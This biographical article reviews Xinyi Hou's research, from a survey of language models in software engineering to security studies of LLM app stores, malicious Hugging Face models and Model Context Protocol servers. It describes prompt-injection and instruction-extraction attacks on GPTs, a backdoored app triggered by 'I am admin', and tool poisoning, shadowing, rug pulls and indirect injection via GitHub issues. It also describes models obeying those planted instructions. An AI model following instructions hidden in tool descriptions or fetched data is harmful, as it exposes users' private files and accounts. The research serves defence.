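# Xinyi Hou: a researcher's path from language models for software engineering to the security of LLM app stores and agent tools

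## Education, research group and the survey of language models for software engineering, 2019–2023

Xinyi Hou is a computer security researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan, China, who studies the software built around large language models and how attackers can abuse it. People read Hou's work mainly for a long survey of how software engineering researchers use language models, which first appeared in 2023, and for a series of security studies. The series began with app stores in 2024 and moved on in 2025 to a protocol that connects AI systems to outside tools. Hou nearly always writes with colleagues, who share the positions taken in these papers.

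A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code in reply to a prompt. An LLM app is a general LLM customised with its maker's instructions and sometimes with files or outside services. An LLM app store, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, lists and distributes these apps. An agent is an LLM-based system that carries out tasks by calling outside tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024, gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data. A program's software supply chain consists of the outside components, packages and distribution channels it depends on. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

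### Training and research group

Hou studied engineering at Northeastern University in Shenyang from September 2019 and received a bachelor's degree in June 2023. According to Hou's homepage, they joined SECURITY PRIDE, a research group at HUST, in September 2022, while still an undergraduate. In September 2023 they began a Ph.D. at HUST's School of Cyber Science and Engineering under Haoyu Wang, who leads the group.

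The homepage lists language models for software engineering and virtual-reality security as Hou's interests, but it has had no news since May 2024 and the list is out of date. The website of FSE 2026, a software engineering conference held in Montreal in July 2026, still gives HUST as Hou's affiliation and lists Hou's paper on threats to MCP. Another 2026 paper with the group, listed in Shenao Wang's *Publications*, is about bugs in vector databases, which let a program search text or images by similarity.

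SECURITY PRIDE stands for "Security, Privacy, and Dependability in Emerging Software Systems". Haoyu Wang joined HUST in January 2022 from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and lists three main research areas: the security, privacy and underground market of mobile apps; blockchain security; and AI for program analysis, together with LLM security. Typical papers examine the privileges that customised versions of Android grant apps, or measure how often sellers of digital collectibles disappear with buyers' money. Hou's later app store studies apply this kind of market-wide measurement to LLM apps.

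Hou's most frequent collaborator is Yanjie Zhao. Zhao's *About Me* lists a doctorate from Monash University in Melbourne, completed in September 2023 under Li Li and John Grundy, and several papers on Android compatibility problems and malware detection. Zhao had already published with Haoyu Wang in 2019 and joined HUST in March 2024. Li and Grundy are co-authors of the 2023 survey, so Zhao's time at Monash probably explains part of its international author list.

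Shenao Wang joined SECURITY PRIDE in the same month as Hou. According to Shenao Wang's *About Me*, which dates from early 2025, Wang was a master's student under Haoyu Wang and worked on malicious code packages, ransomware and the LLM supply chain. Shenao Wang did not work on the survey but co-authored several of the app store papers and the MCP study.

### Which papers are Hou's

Several researchers share the name Xinyi Hou, and bibliographic databases mix up their papers. The *Xinyi Hou* page on DBLP, the standard index of computer science papers, includes two articles from 2009 and 2011 on reconstructing and simulating traffic accidents. Those cannot be by someone who began a bachelor's degree in 2019. The page also lists work on brain scans after stroke treatment and on reconstructing hand shapes from photographs, with entirely different co-authors.

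Affiliation and co-authors are the best guide to which papers are Hou's. Haoyu Wang and Yanjie Zhao both co-authored every paper about LLMs in the DBLP list. The profile *Xinyi Hou* on the conference site Researchr gives the HUST affiliation and lists nine conference contributions from 2024 and 2025. A 2022 conference paper on predicting the paths of vehicles remains doubtful. Hou was an undergraduate at the time, their homepage does not list the paper, and none of its other authors appears in the group's work on LLMs.

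The mixing also makes citation totals unreliable. In May 2026, the Rankless profile *Xinyi Hou*, which draws on the open database OpenAlex, showed 466 indexed citations, but 168 of them were to a 2015 article on the anti-inflammatory effects of a plant compound. Citation counts for single papers are more reliable. The survey had 281 indexed citations, while the HUST researcher's next most cited paper, a research agenda on the LLM supply chain, had seven. Rankless counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, which leaves out much recent work, so 281 is best read as a minimum.

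### The review of language models for software engineering

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Hou, Zhao et al., 2023) is a survey intended to cover all research on using LLMs to build, test and maintain software. It went online on 21 August 2023, about two months after Hou's graduation and shortly before the start of their Ph.D. The paper has ten authors from five universities in mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Australia. Its first page lists Hou and Zhao as co-first authors and Haoyu Wang as corresponding author. *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, a leading journal in the field, accepted the paper in August 2024 and published it that year at 79 pages.

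The paper is a systematic literature review, meaning a survey that finds and selects papers by stated search and inclusion rules. It asks four questions:

1. Which LLMs have researchers used for software engineering tasks?
2. How do they collect, clean and format the data?
3. How do they tune, prompt and evaluate the models?
4. Which tasks have LLMs handled effectively so far?

The authors kept adding papers to the collection as the field grew. Their April 2024 revision, already in the journal's layout, covers 395 papers from January 2017 to January 2024. The first version must have covered fewer, since 46 of the 395 date from January 2024.

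To find the papers, the authors first went through 4,618 articles from six leading conferences and journals and picked out 51 relevant ones. These helped them choose search terms for seven databases. The terms were deliberately broad and included "machine learning" and "deep learning", so the initial search returned a very large number of papers.

| Stage of selection | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Database search | 218,765 |
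| Papers under eight pages dropped | 80,611 |
| Titles, abstracts and keywords screened | 5,078 |
| Publication venues checked | 1,172 |
| Manual search results merged in, duplicates removed | 810 |
| Full texts read and quality judged | 382 |
| References and citations followed up | 395 |

(The seven database counts in the paper actually add up to 215,765. The slip makes no difference to the outcome.)

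In the last step, Hou and colleagues followed the references of the 382 papers and the later works that cite them. This gave 5,152 new candidates, of which only 13 were kept. The low yield suggests that the search terms missed little, but it cannot show that the filters were right, because the new candidates went through the same selection process as the papers from the original search.

The survey's rules exclude work that has not been peer reviewed, but the authors made an exception for preprints from 2023 and 2024 because so many papers in the young field were still awaiting a decision. As a result, 241 of the 395 papers, about 61%, are preprints. To compensate, the authors assessed the quality of each paper, scoring it from 0 to 3 on seven criteria, such as the clarity of its motivation and the detail of its experimental set-up, and required 80% of the maximum score. For preprints, they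 dropped the criterion about the venue's reputation and lowered the maximum to match. It is unclear how many papers this test excluded, since the text gives 382 as the number of papers both before and after the scoring.

### What the review found

The survey's clearest result is the growth of the field, with seven papers in the collection from 2020, 13 from 2021, 56 from 2022 and 273 from 2023.

Over the same years, researchers changed the kind of model they used. The review sorts more than 70 LLMs into three designs. Encoder-only models such as BERT turn a passage into an internal representation, which suits tasks like locating the file that contains a bug. Decoder-only models such as the GPT series generate one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and are better suited to generating code. Encoder-decoder models build a representation of the input and then generate text from it, and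 researchers have used them to summarise code or translate it between programming languages. In 2020 nearly all the work relied on encoder-only models. By 2023 decoder-only models made up 70.7% of the count and encoder-only models 15.4%. The review calls the items it counts "papers", but it gives 142 for 2022, a year from which it includes only 56 papers. The unit must therefore be uses of a model, and one paper can contribute several.

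Attention to different areas of software engineering was very uneven. Hou and colleagues identified 85 tasks and grouped them under six activities. Software development accounted for 56.65% of the total, maintenance for 22.71% and quality assurance for 15.14%. Requirements engineering, which establishes what a program should do, accounted for 3.9%, and design and management for less than 1% each. The most frequent task was code generation, which appears 118 times, followed by program repair, with 35.

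The studies used both older and newer methods to apply models to their tasks. In 83 studies, researchers retrained all of a model's parameters on data for the task, mostly with BERT-type models. Only eight used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Many others left the model unchanged and adjusted the prompt instead. The prompt included a few worked examples in 88 studies and none in 79, and in 18 it led the model through intermediate reasoning steps.

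As a guide to practice, the review's evidence looks weakest in its data. Of the 374 papers that state where their data came from, 235 used public datasets and six used data from companies. Hou and colleagues concede that academic test data may not resemble industry data, and one study they summarise supports this. Pearce and colleagues found that LLMs repaired every synthetic and handmade security flaw they were given but struggled to write working code for flaws from real projects.

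This matters for the fourth question, which asks what LLMs had done effectively. The review answers it mostly by counting the papers on each task, which measures researchers' interest. Where it reports performance, it relays the results of individual studies without pooling them, and those studies used different models, benchmarks and measures. The most common measure for generation tasks was BLEU, used in 62 studies. BLEU scores how far the output overlaps with a reference text, so a program can score well and still fail to run. Pass@k, used in 54 studies, is more informative about code because it checks whether at least one of k attempts passes a set of tests. The 118 entries for code generation therefore show how much attention the task received, but they are weak evidence that the models were good at it.

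The authors acknowledge several limits. Their keywords may have missed papers, incomplete bibliographic records may have caused errors in the automatic filtering, and the manual steps depended on personal judgement. They asked two experienced reviewers to check the selection and published their materials so that others could repeat it. They also warn that test problems may have leaked into the models' training data and inflated published scores, and they note that CodeBERT, a BERT-type model for code, did markedly worse when researchers only renamed the variables in a program.

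### What later surveys changed

Much of the review is now out of date. In 2024 it stated that Gemini, Claude and Llama had "not yet found widespread application" in software engineering, and Codex and ChatGPT led its comparison of models for program repair.

What counts as an LLM was open to dispute from the beginning. *Towards an Understanding of Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2023), which appeared in the same month as Hou's review, said that the subject lacked a systematic review and offered one. It covered only papers published after 2022 and models with at least 0.8 billion parameters, because the meaning of "large" had shifted and made earlier literature potentially outdated. CodeBERT, with 125 million parameters, falls well below that threshold. Hou and colleagues noted that researchers had not agreed on a minimum size and included the smaller models. BERT alone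 appears in 50 of the studies they reviewed. The stricter definition is closer to what people now mean by an LLM, but the looser one is more useful to a historian of the field because without it the review could not show the move from BERT to GPT.

Other general surveys followed within months, among them *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), which cites Hou's. Later surveys covered narrower areas. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of one such area, refers to separate surveys on software testing, on requirements, and on LLM-based agents, the last by Liu and colleagues. On agents, Hou and colleagues had only recommended "collaborative LLMs", combinations of several models, as a direction for future work. By May 2026 there were enough surveys of code generation to be reviewed together in *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based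 Code Generating Tasks* (2026).

*What Survives the Next Model?* (2026) benchmarks specialised LLM techniques against single prompts. Much of Hou's review catalogues such techniques. If a plain prompt to a newer model does as well as an elaborate method from 2023, the catalogue is still useful as a record but loses most of its value as advice.

Security is a small part of the review. Vulnerability detection, with 18 entries, is the largest task under quality assurance, but those entries concern using LLMs to inspect ordinary code. The review covers the dangers of the models themselves in a few sentences: they may write insecure code, and an attacker might plant flaws in their training data that carry over into the code they generate. The selection rules excluded papers that apply software engineering methods to LLMs, which left little room for more. Hou's next papers, from April 2024, took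 up that excluded subject and treated LLMs and the apps built on them as software that itself needs examining.

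## The move to LLM app stores and their security, 2024–2025

In April and May 2024, Hou and their colleagues at HUST posted four papers about LLMs as products that people build on, share and sell. Two are research plans, and two report data gathered from OpenAI's GPT Store. Hou was first author of only one, the paper presenting the dataset that the group's later store studies relied on.

### Two research plans and the first data

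In *LLM App Store Analysis* (2024), first author Yanjie Zhao, second author Hou and their colleagues proposed studying LLM app stores much as researchers had studied mobile app stores. Researchers would first collect the apps and their user feedback, then look for security and privacy risks, and finally study the market. An LLM app runs on the store owner's model and computers, not on the user's phone. A security researcher therefore has to inspect what the app's maker added, such as the instructions and any reference documents (knowledge files), which stores often keep hidden. At the time, OpenAI claimed that the GPT Store had more than three million apps, and Character.AI, which specialises in virtual characters, had over 200 million visits a month.

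Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), with Shenao Wang as first author and Hou as third, took a wider view in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*. They define the LLM supply chain as a network S = (C, D), where C is a set of components (computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications) and D is the dependencies between them. Faults can spread through nine kinds of dependency, such as dataset to model or model to application. A biased dataset, for example, can affect every model trained on it and then every app built on those models. The definition identifies where problems can spread but gives no way to tell which routes matter most. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024), a later paper by other researchers, puts more weight on the basic components and the supply relationships between them. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, since Wang and colleagues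 also build their definition from components and dependencies. According to DBLP, the journal that had published Hou's survey published both plans in 2025.

OpenAI calls the apps in its store GPTs. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), on which Hou was third author, examines how the store sorts GPTs, what makes them popular and how easily attackers can misuse them. Popularity had little to do with ratings. Across eight categories, the rank correlation between a GPT's number of conversations and its average rating lay between −0.15 and 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Much-used GPTs had more recent updates. The time since a GPT's last update, divided by its age, averaged 0.25 to 0.55 for the 100 most used GPTs in each category and 0.83 to 0.96 for little-used ones. Su and colleagues suggest that updates attract users, but the makers of popular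 GPTs also have more reason to keep updating them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

For the security part of their study, Su and colleagues ran scripted attacks on 1,000 GPTs. The scripts got 946 to drop their task and follow the attacker, 920 to reveal their instructions, 773 to produce content that their safeguards should have blocked, and 412 to leak their knowledge files. The sample favoured GPTs that could run code and handle files, but a representative one would probably still show very high rates for the first two attacks. The study found much less actual abuse. Eight GPTs offered services that OpenAI bans, such as virtual girlfriends, two had suspicious jumps in their conversation counts, and none sent users to malicious websites.

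Hou led the work on *GPTZoo* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that records 21 attributes of 730,420 GPTs. The team took most of the data from GPTs App, an unofficial directory, because OpenAI's store has no full list and only lets users search by keyword. Hardly anyone used most of these GPTs. The dataset shows no conversations for 414,720 of them and only ten each for another 262,473, which together make up 93% of the total.

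To obtain the hidden instructions, the team used software that chatted with each GPT and prompted it to print its own set-up text. Su and colleagues had counted this same leak as a vulnerability. By late May, the team had collected the contents of more than 16,000 GPTs. Other researchers could request the descriptive data, but the team withheld the instructions and files on ethical grounds.

### The app store security study

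The group's largest study of the stores, *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024), followed in July. It covered 786,036 apps collected over five months from six stores: the GPT Store, FlowGPT, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze and Cici, and Character.AI. Hou and Yanjie Zhao contributed equally. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in computer security, accepted the paper for 2025.

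Hou and colleagues group the dangers into three layers. Apps with abusive potential are suspicious but not proven harmful. For example, their public description may not match their instructions. Apps with malicious intent have harmful content in the instructions themselves. Apps with exploitable vulnerabilities will help someone attack other people.

To find apps that could be abused, the researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, compare each of 42,892 apps' descriptions with its instructions and score how well they matched from 0 to 1. About 35% of the apps scored below 0.6. One FlowGPT app had the description "hello im is a xarin is very good", while its instructions told it to accept dangerous requests, including for ransomware. But a low score can also mean that a one-line description leaves things out, and mismatched details and missing information were frequent reasons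 for the lowest scores.

The researchers also compared the data that outside services handle with what privacy policies declare. They concluded that 1,688 of 5,767 service definitions, or 29%, involve undeclared sensitive data. At the top of their list is the US National Park Service's data service, which they mark as collecting longitude, latitude, photos and passport details. Fields like these more likely describe parks than visitors, which casts doubt on the method.

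They used two static checks for malicious intent, both of which analysed an app's text without running the app. The first used ToxicDict, a dictionary of 31,783 words in 14 categories and eight languages. They compiled it from store policies and public word lists, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extend and translate it. An app failed this check if its instructions contained at least two of the words. In the second check, Llama 3 8B scored the instructions in the same 14 categories, and an app failed if its scores added up to 0.6 or more. They labelled by hand ten cases where the model gave no usable answer, and used these to correct it. They counted an app as malicious only if it failed both checks.

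The researchers needed live tests to find exploitable vulnerabilities. They searched the 31,494 apps that had failed at least one static check for 232 keywords linked to five kinds of attack. They then sent harmful requests to the apps that matched, using five prompts for each kind of attack and up to three tries per prompt. The prompts asked plainly for harmful content, such as a phishing email written as if from a company's IT department, without trying to get around the model's safeguards. The researchers used code-checking tools to look for errors in the programs the apps returned, and ran the malware in an isolated test environment. Three volunteers rated how convincing the fake messages were.

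| Layer | Apps found | Share of all 786,036 | What the authors examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive potential | 16,376 | 2.1% | Mainly 42,892 apps with both texts and 5,498 with outside services |
| Malicious intent | 15,996 | 2.0% | 57,317 apps with instructions |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities | 616 | 0.08% | Keyword matches among 31,494 suspect apps |

The layers overlap, so the counts do not add up to a total of unsafe apps. More than half of the apps with mismatched descriptions also had harmful content.

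### Why the shares are not prevalence rates

The researchers had instructions for only 57,317 of the 786,036 apps, or 7.3%, and could not test the instructions of the rest. The full total is therefore the wrong denominator for calculating the share of malicious apps. Among the apps with instructions, 27.9% counted as malicious, but that is not a prevalence rate either, because the stores contributed so unevenly.

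| Store | Apps collected | Apps with instructions | Share of these with "malicious intent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.2% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.3% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.3% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | none to check |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.8% |

FlowGPT supplied 4% of the apps but 44% of the instructions and about 85% of the apps with malicious intent. If each store's rate held for all of its apps, the overall rate would be close to 6%, but nobody knows whether makers who publish their instructions resemble those who hide them. Character.AI's rate is also unreliable because the researchers found its apps by searching for 232 keywords from ToxicDict's categories, which skewed the sample towards harmful content.

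The term "malicious intent" is also misleading, because most of what the checks caught was sexual content, violence and profanity. FlowGPT allows adult content if the maker marks it as such, and 11,462 of the apps marked as adult had public instructions. Hou and colleagues detected malicious intent in 78% of them, or roughly 8,900 apps, which is more than half of the 15,996. Some of these apps may well be harmful, but many were presumably giving users the adult content they were marked as containing.

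The dictionary adds to the problem because it includes "love", "power" and "fight". Its most frequent hits include "violent" and "explicit", which a maker might easily use when telling an app what to avoid. Requiring a second check by Llama should have removed some of these errors. The authors call the two checks largely consistent, but they agreed on only half of the apps that either flagged. Two unrelated checks that each flagged as many apps would have agreed on about 9,800 by chance. The preprint reports no hand-checked sample of the 15,996, so the error rate is unknown.

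The 616 apps are better evidence, because the researchers saw them produce the harmful material. They list 198 apps under malware, 172 under denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service until it fails), 171 under disinformation, 47 under data theft and 28 under phishing. They did not compare the apps with the underlying models, so the study doesn't show whether customising ChatGPT added any danger or whether plain ChatGPT would have written the same phishing email.

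Hou and colleagues also tested whether the stores would block a malicious app. They submitted a task manager called TaskMaster to the GPT Store and a note-taking app called NoteMaster to FlowGPT, each with a file of phishing addresses. TaskMaster behaved normally until a user typed "I am admin", then gave out addresses from the file. Both stores accepted the apps, and the researchers then deleted them. Two apps are a tiny sample, but this result at least does not depend on a word list.

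The authors acknowledge mostly limits in coverage. The six stores may not represent the rest, some disclosed far more than others, and automated criteria may miss some kinds of malicious behaviour. False alarms seem to be the larger problem, but the authors say less about them.

Hou and colleagues end by calling for stronger regulation and better enforcement, though they do not propose a particular law. Their evidence supports the call for better enforcement more than the call for stronger regulation. All six stores had terms of service, though Coze and Cici lacked usage guidelines for developers. During the five months, 5,462 apps disappeared, and they thought only 132 of these had probably broken a rule.

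Hou and colleagues renamed the third layer "LLM apps with backdoors" in a later version, apparently the conference paper, which covers the same 786,036 apps. The new name fits TaskMaster, which has a secret command, better than it fits an app that only answers a harmful request.

The counts are for 2024, and at least one store soon changed its rules. In July 2024 FlowGPT removed the option to show an app only to chosen users, which the researchers had used for one version of NoteMaster. The group returned to the subject in August 2025 with LaQual, a framework for automatically judging the quality of LLM apps. Hou was the second author.

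### Copied names and copied apps

The July study examined each app separately, so it could not detect imitations. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (2024), joint first authors Yinglin Xie and Hou and their colleagues searched the same six stores for them. In this paper, squatting means giving an app a name identical or very similar to that of a known app, and cloning means copying what the app does.

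Xie and colleagues' tool, LLMappCrazy, makes 14 kinds of change to a popular app's name, such as dropping a hyphen or adding an emoji or the word "pro". They then searched for apps with the resulting names. The tool extends AppCrazy, which Haoyu Wang and others had built for mobile apps. To find clones, Xie and colleagues looked for identical descriptions or instructions, then for instructions that differed in no more than 5% of their characters, and finally used the language model BERT to find instructions with nearly the same meaning.

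They report 3,509 squatting apps and 9,575 clones. They also inspected 347 of the squatting apps and 370 of the clones by hand, which makes this study easier to interpret than the July one. They judged 18.7% of the sampled squatting apps and 4.9% of the sampled clones malicious. According to the abstract, the malicious behaviour included phishing, malware and aggressive advertising. The detailed results are milder, with most of the malicious apps steering users towards sexual, violent or illegal content. One squatting app linked to an unknown website and three clones made fraudulent promises, but the breakdown includes no malware or injected advertising.

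Many of the names are too ordinary to count as stolen. In a trial on ten popular apps, LLMappCrazy yielded 206 candidates, compared with 28 for AppCrazy, but 106 of the 206 were variations on "Python". Xie and colleagues counted 5,834 squatting apps for the 1,000 most popular GPTs, but only 2,871 after excluding very common names. They acknowledge that developers often choose the same name by accident. The clone counts have a related weakness, since matching texts do not show which app came first. The most used "clone", with 27.5 million conversations, may be the original. The team presented the work in the industry track of the FSE conference in June 2025.

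### Malicious code in shared models

In the supply chain agenda's terms, apps depend on models, which can carry dangers of their own. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Jian Zhao, Shenao Wang and colleagues searched for malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models and datasets. Hou was the fourth author.

The danger comes from how developers save models. Over half of the models on the site used pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as data. When a user loads a pickle file, the computer may run whatever code the file's author put in it. Some datasets came with loading scripts that also ran automatically.

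Existing scanners mostly looked for the names of risky functions, which leads to false alarms. One of these functions, getattr, accounted for 91% of the hits in this study, and the authors found no malicious use of it. Their own system, MalHug, unpacks a file without running it, reconstructs any code inside and traces where the data goes. Code that reads details of the user's system and passes them to a network connection, for example, looks like theft. MalHug also searches for known patterns of malicious commands, and experienced researchers reviewed what it found.

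MalHug ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets and found 91 malicious models (about one in 7,800) and nine malicious loading scripts. Ten of the models, all from one account, opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. One loading script stole passwords from the Chrome browser. Some of the code consisted of harmless demonstrations by security researchers.

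This is the firmest evidence in the group's 2024 papers, because the researchers recovered the code itself and published it for others to check. It is harder to say how much MalHug missed, because no good collection of known malicious models existed to test it on, and the researchers compared it with other scanners by features, not results. They also warn that attackers could disguise their code from this kind of analysis, although they had not yet seen anyone do so.

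Software makers were already closing some of these routes when the paper appeared. Hugging Face planned to stop running dataset scripts unless the user explicitly allowed it. Keras, a library for building models, had tightened the feature that 15 of the 91 malicious models exploited.

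## The study of Model Context Protocol threats, 2025

Hou's app store studies looked for bad apps. In March 2025, *The Next Frontier of LLM Applications* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2025) criticized the stores themselves, because an app made for one store depends on that store's model and interfaces, and its developer has to rebuild it for another. Developers can avoid the stores by building agents with programming frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGPT, but these frameworks also lack a standard way to share components. Hou, Zhao and Wang want an open ecosystem in which apps, agents and devices from different companies work together.

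They propose splitting LLM applications into three layers. The application layer contains the maker's choices, such as instructions, reference files and plugins. The protocol layer handles identity, permissions and communication, and assigns parts of a task to different computers. The hardware layer covers the chips and devices, including AI earbuds and glasses. A developer could then change the model or the device without rewriting the app. The argument rests mostly on a comparison with ordinary software, where engineers split large programs into small services for similar reasons. The comparison is plausible, but the paper has no prototype or estimate of how much work the closed stores waste.

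Openness makes security harder, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge some of the problems. People install and update plugins while a system is in use, which makes it hard to check that a plugin is still the one they trusted. Isolating plugins slows them down, and strictly limiting what they can reach makes them less useful. Hou and colleagues favour decentralised identifiers, which let an app or device prove its identity without a central authority. They do not say who would remove a malicious app once no single company runs the store.

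MCP appears in that paper only as one of three new protocols that might support an open ecosystem. On 30 March 2025, Hou, Yanjie Zhao, Shenao Wang and Haoyu Wang posted a study of MCP alone, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and by October they had rewritten much of it. The study appeared in the same journal as Hou's 2023 survey.

### How a request travels through MCP

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the open bug reports for a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Cursor is the host, the application the programmer sees. Inside the host, a client maintains a connection to one MCP server, in this case a small program that fetches information from GitHub. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that MCP servers are usually programs people install on their own computers, rather than distant machines as the word "server" might suggest.

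When the client connects, the server sends it a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The host gives this list to the model together with the programmer's request. The model reads the descriptions, picks the tool that lists bug reports and fills in the name of the project. The client passes the call to the server, which fetches the reports from GitHub, and the client returns the result to the host. The model then reads the result and writes its answer. Besides tools, a server can offer data and ready-made prompts.

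The programmer typed one sentence, but the model also read tool descriptions and bug reports written by other people. It has no reliable way to tell information from instructions in these texts, and several of the attacks in the study exploit this.

### From nine risks to sixteen

The April 2025 text divides a server's life into creation, operation and update, and assigns three risks to each phase. The October text uses four phases (creation, deployment, operation and maintenance) and breaks them down into 16 activities, such as declaring what a server can do or managing a user's session. It also lists 16 threats, grouped by source.

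| Source of the threat | Kept from April | New in October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious developers (7) | Look-alike server names; tools with the same name; hidden commands and backdoors | Persuasive tool descriptions; tool poisoning; servers that turn malicious; cross-server shadowing |
| External attackers (2) | Tampered installers | Indirect prompt injection |
| Malicious users (4) | Sandbox escape | Credential theft; tool chaining abuse; unauthorised access |
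| Security flaws (3) | Reinstalled vulnerable versions; privileges that outlast an update; configuration drift | None |

Eight of the nine April risks remain, some under new names. The ninth, in which two tools use the same typed shortcut, no longer has its own entry. Persuasive descriptions are only partly new, since the April text discussed them under the risk of tools with the same name.

The added threats include cross-server shadowing, in which a malicious server interferes with the tools of an honest one connected to the same agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in outside data, such as a GitHub bug report, that the model fetches during a normal task. Credential theft is easy because many users, following set-up guides, save their access keys as plain text in a standard place. Tool chaining abuse combines steps that are harmless on their own, such as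 reading a file and saving a copy elsewhere, to cause harm.

Sorting threats by source helps a reader decide whom to guard against, but the categories are loose. The abstract calls all four attacker types, though one of them is security flaws. The paper lists sandbox escape, in which a program gets out of its restricted environment, under malicious users, but its discussion of that threat is mostly about badly configured servers and hosts.

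Others had publicly described several of the added attacks months before the October text. Invariant Labs, an agent security company, published *MCP Security Notification* (2025) on 1 April, two days after Hou's study. The company wrote that it had discovered tool poisoning, and it gave the attack its name. On 9 April Willison discussed an essay that Elena Cross had published a few days earlier, which covered tool shadowing and "rug pulls", the usual term for servers that turn malicious after gaining trust. The October text is therefore best read as collecting and organizing known dangers. Its claim to be the first security analysis covering every stage of a server's life is about breadth, not the discovery of the attacks.

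### Four ways to mislead a user or a model

Look-alike names are the simplest of the attacks. If a trusted server is called "github-mcp", an attacker can register "mcp-github" and wait for people to install the wrong one. MCP clients also select servers by name and description, so they can choose the wrong one too. The attacker's server may then receive private data meant for the real one. Hou and colleagues suggest strict naming rules, cryptographic checks of a server's identity and reputation systems. Xie and colleagues had found the same trick in the LLM app stores, but they also found many innocent developers who had picked the same ordinary name, so a naming rule for MCP would need someone to settle such cases.

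An attacker can also leave the name alone and write a persuasive description. The authors illustrate this with three tools that do the same addition, one of which has a description that praises it. The model chose that one. Since all three return the same sum, the choice cannot reflect a difference in quality, but without repeated trials it could be due to chance or the order of the list. The April text reports a similar observation from the group's own experiments, in which a client was more likely to select a tool whose description said "this tool should be prioritized", even if the tool was worse than the alternatives.

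The maker of a poor tool may take business from better ones, or the favoured tool may itself be malicious. The authors propose checking descriptions for manipulative wording, showing the tools in random order, labelling verified servers and training models to resist such language. Random order would remove any advantage from being listed first, but it wouldn't weaken the effect of praise in the descriptions. Manipulative wording may also be hard to detect. The October text cites experiments in which a different Wang and colleagues used a process modelled on evolution to produce descriptions that kept attracting the model while looking harmless to users and automated detectors.

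In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions for the model. The example is again an addition tool. Its code only adds two numbers, but its description includes instructions to read a file from the user's computer and send it to an outside address before giving the sum. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing, because the harmful part is written in ordinary English. The user gets the right answer and has little reason to be suspicious.

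Against this, Hou and colleagues recommend scanning descriptions before publication or installation for phrases such as "read file" or "send to URL". They also recommend that the host watch for odd behaviour, such as a calculator using the network, and strip commands out of a description before the model sees it. Watching for odd behaviour looks the most promising, because it depends on what the tool does and not on how its maker words the description. Phrase matching would also flag honest file and email tools, and stripping commands would remove the ones in many honest descriptions that tell the model when to use the tool. Hou and colleagues don't estimate how often the filters would raise false alarms.

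Hou and co-authors say that the harm from a poisoned tool begins only once the model has called it, but their own example of cross-server shadowing suggests otherwise. In that example, the description of an addition tool includes an instruction to redirect emails. When the user asks the model to send an email, the model follows that instruction without calling the addition tool. To defend against shadowing, they suggest giving every tool a full name that includes its server. That would prevent mix-ups between tools with the same name but wouldn't stop this attack, which works through the description.

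In a rug pull, a developer publishes a useful server, waits until people have installed it and then makes it malicious. In the paper's example, a news server first returns real headlines from Reuters and the BBC, but later leaves out bad news about a company and adds promotion. Hou and co-authors recommend fixing the installed version so that it cannot change without the user's knowledge. They also recommend builds that others can reproduce, cryptographic signatures and clear notice of updates. Fixing the version should protect users for as long as they refuse the malicious update. A signature is weaker protection because it proves who released the new version, and in a rug pull that person is the attacker.

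### How much the demonstrations prove

The authors wrote the malicious servers themselves and ran them in an isolated test setting, although the abstract describes the examples as real-world case studies. The examples show that the attacks are feasible. The authors didn't measure how often each attack succeeds or compare models, so the study doesn't establish which of the 16 threats is most urgent or whether a newer model would resist them.

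Some examples are also weaker than their captions. According to its caption, the poisoned addition tool leaked sensitive data in the background. In the printed exchange, the model fails to read the file and only simulates sending data, so no secret leaves the computer. The target is a public encryption key, which people share freely, and the model's reply tells the user that it has carried out background steps. The example still shows the essential point, which is that the model tried to follow instructions in a tool description.

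The news server's code contains both versions of its behaviour from the start and is meant to switch after the first run. No update takes place, so pinning the server to one version would not help against it. As printed, the code would not switch, because it looks for the marker of a first run in the wrong place.

In the example of tool chaining, Hou and colleagues say that the model combined harmless tools without being told to. But the user asked for every step: reading a settings file, using the passwords in it to query a database, and saving the results in a public folder. The example shows that an agent may follow a dangerous request, which matters if the user is malicious, but it is poor evidence that models put together such chains by themselves.

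The demonstration of indirect prompt injection is more convincing. The user asks only for the bug reports of a public project. One report contains an instruction to open a private project, and the model follows it and retrieves confidential text. The attacker needs no special access, since anyone can post a report on a public project. Even here, the text only reaches the user's own session, and a real attacker would need a further step to get it out. The paper recommends treating whatever a tool returns as possibly hostile, which is sound advice but doesn't solve the hard problem of recognising a hidden instruction.

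### A fast-growing and untidy market

These threats were worth studying in early 2025 because people were adopting MCP so quickly. The April text lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe among the companies that supported or used it. Anthropic had not opened an official marketplace, so volunteers and small companies ran their own lists of servers. The study found 15 such collections. The largest, MCP.so, listed 4,774 servers in late March 2025 and 16,592 by September.

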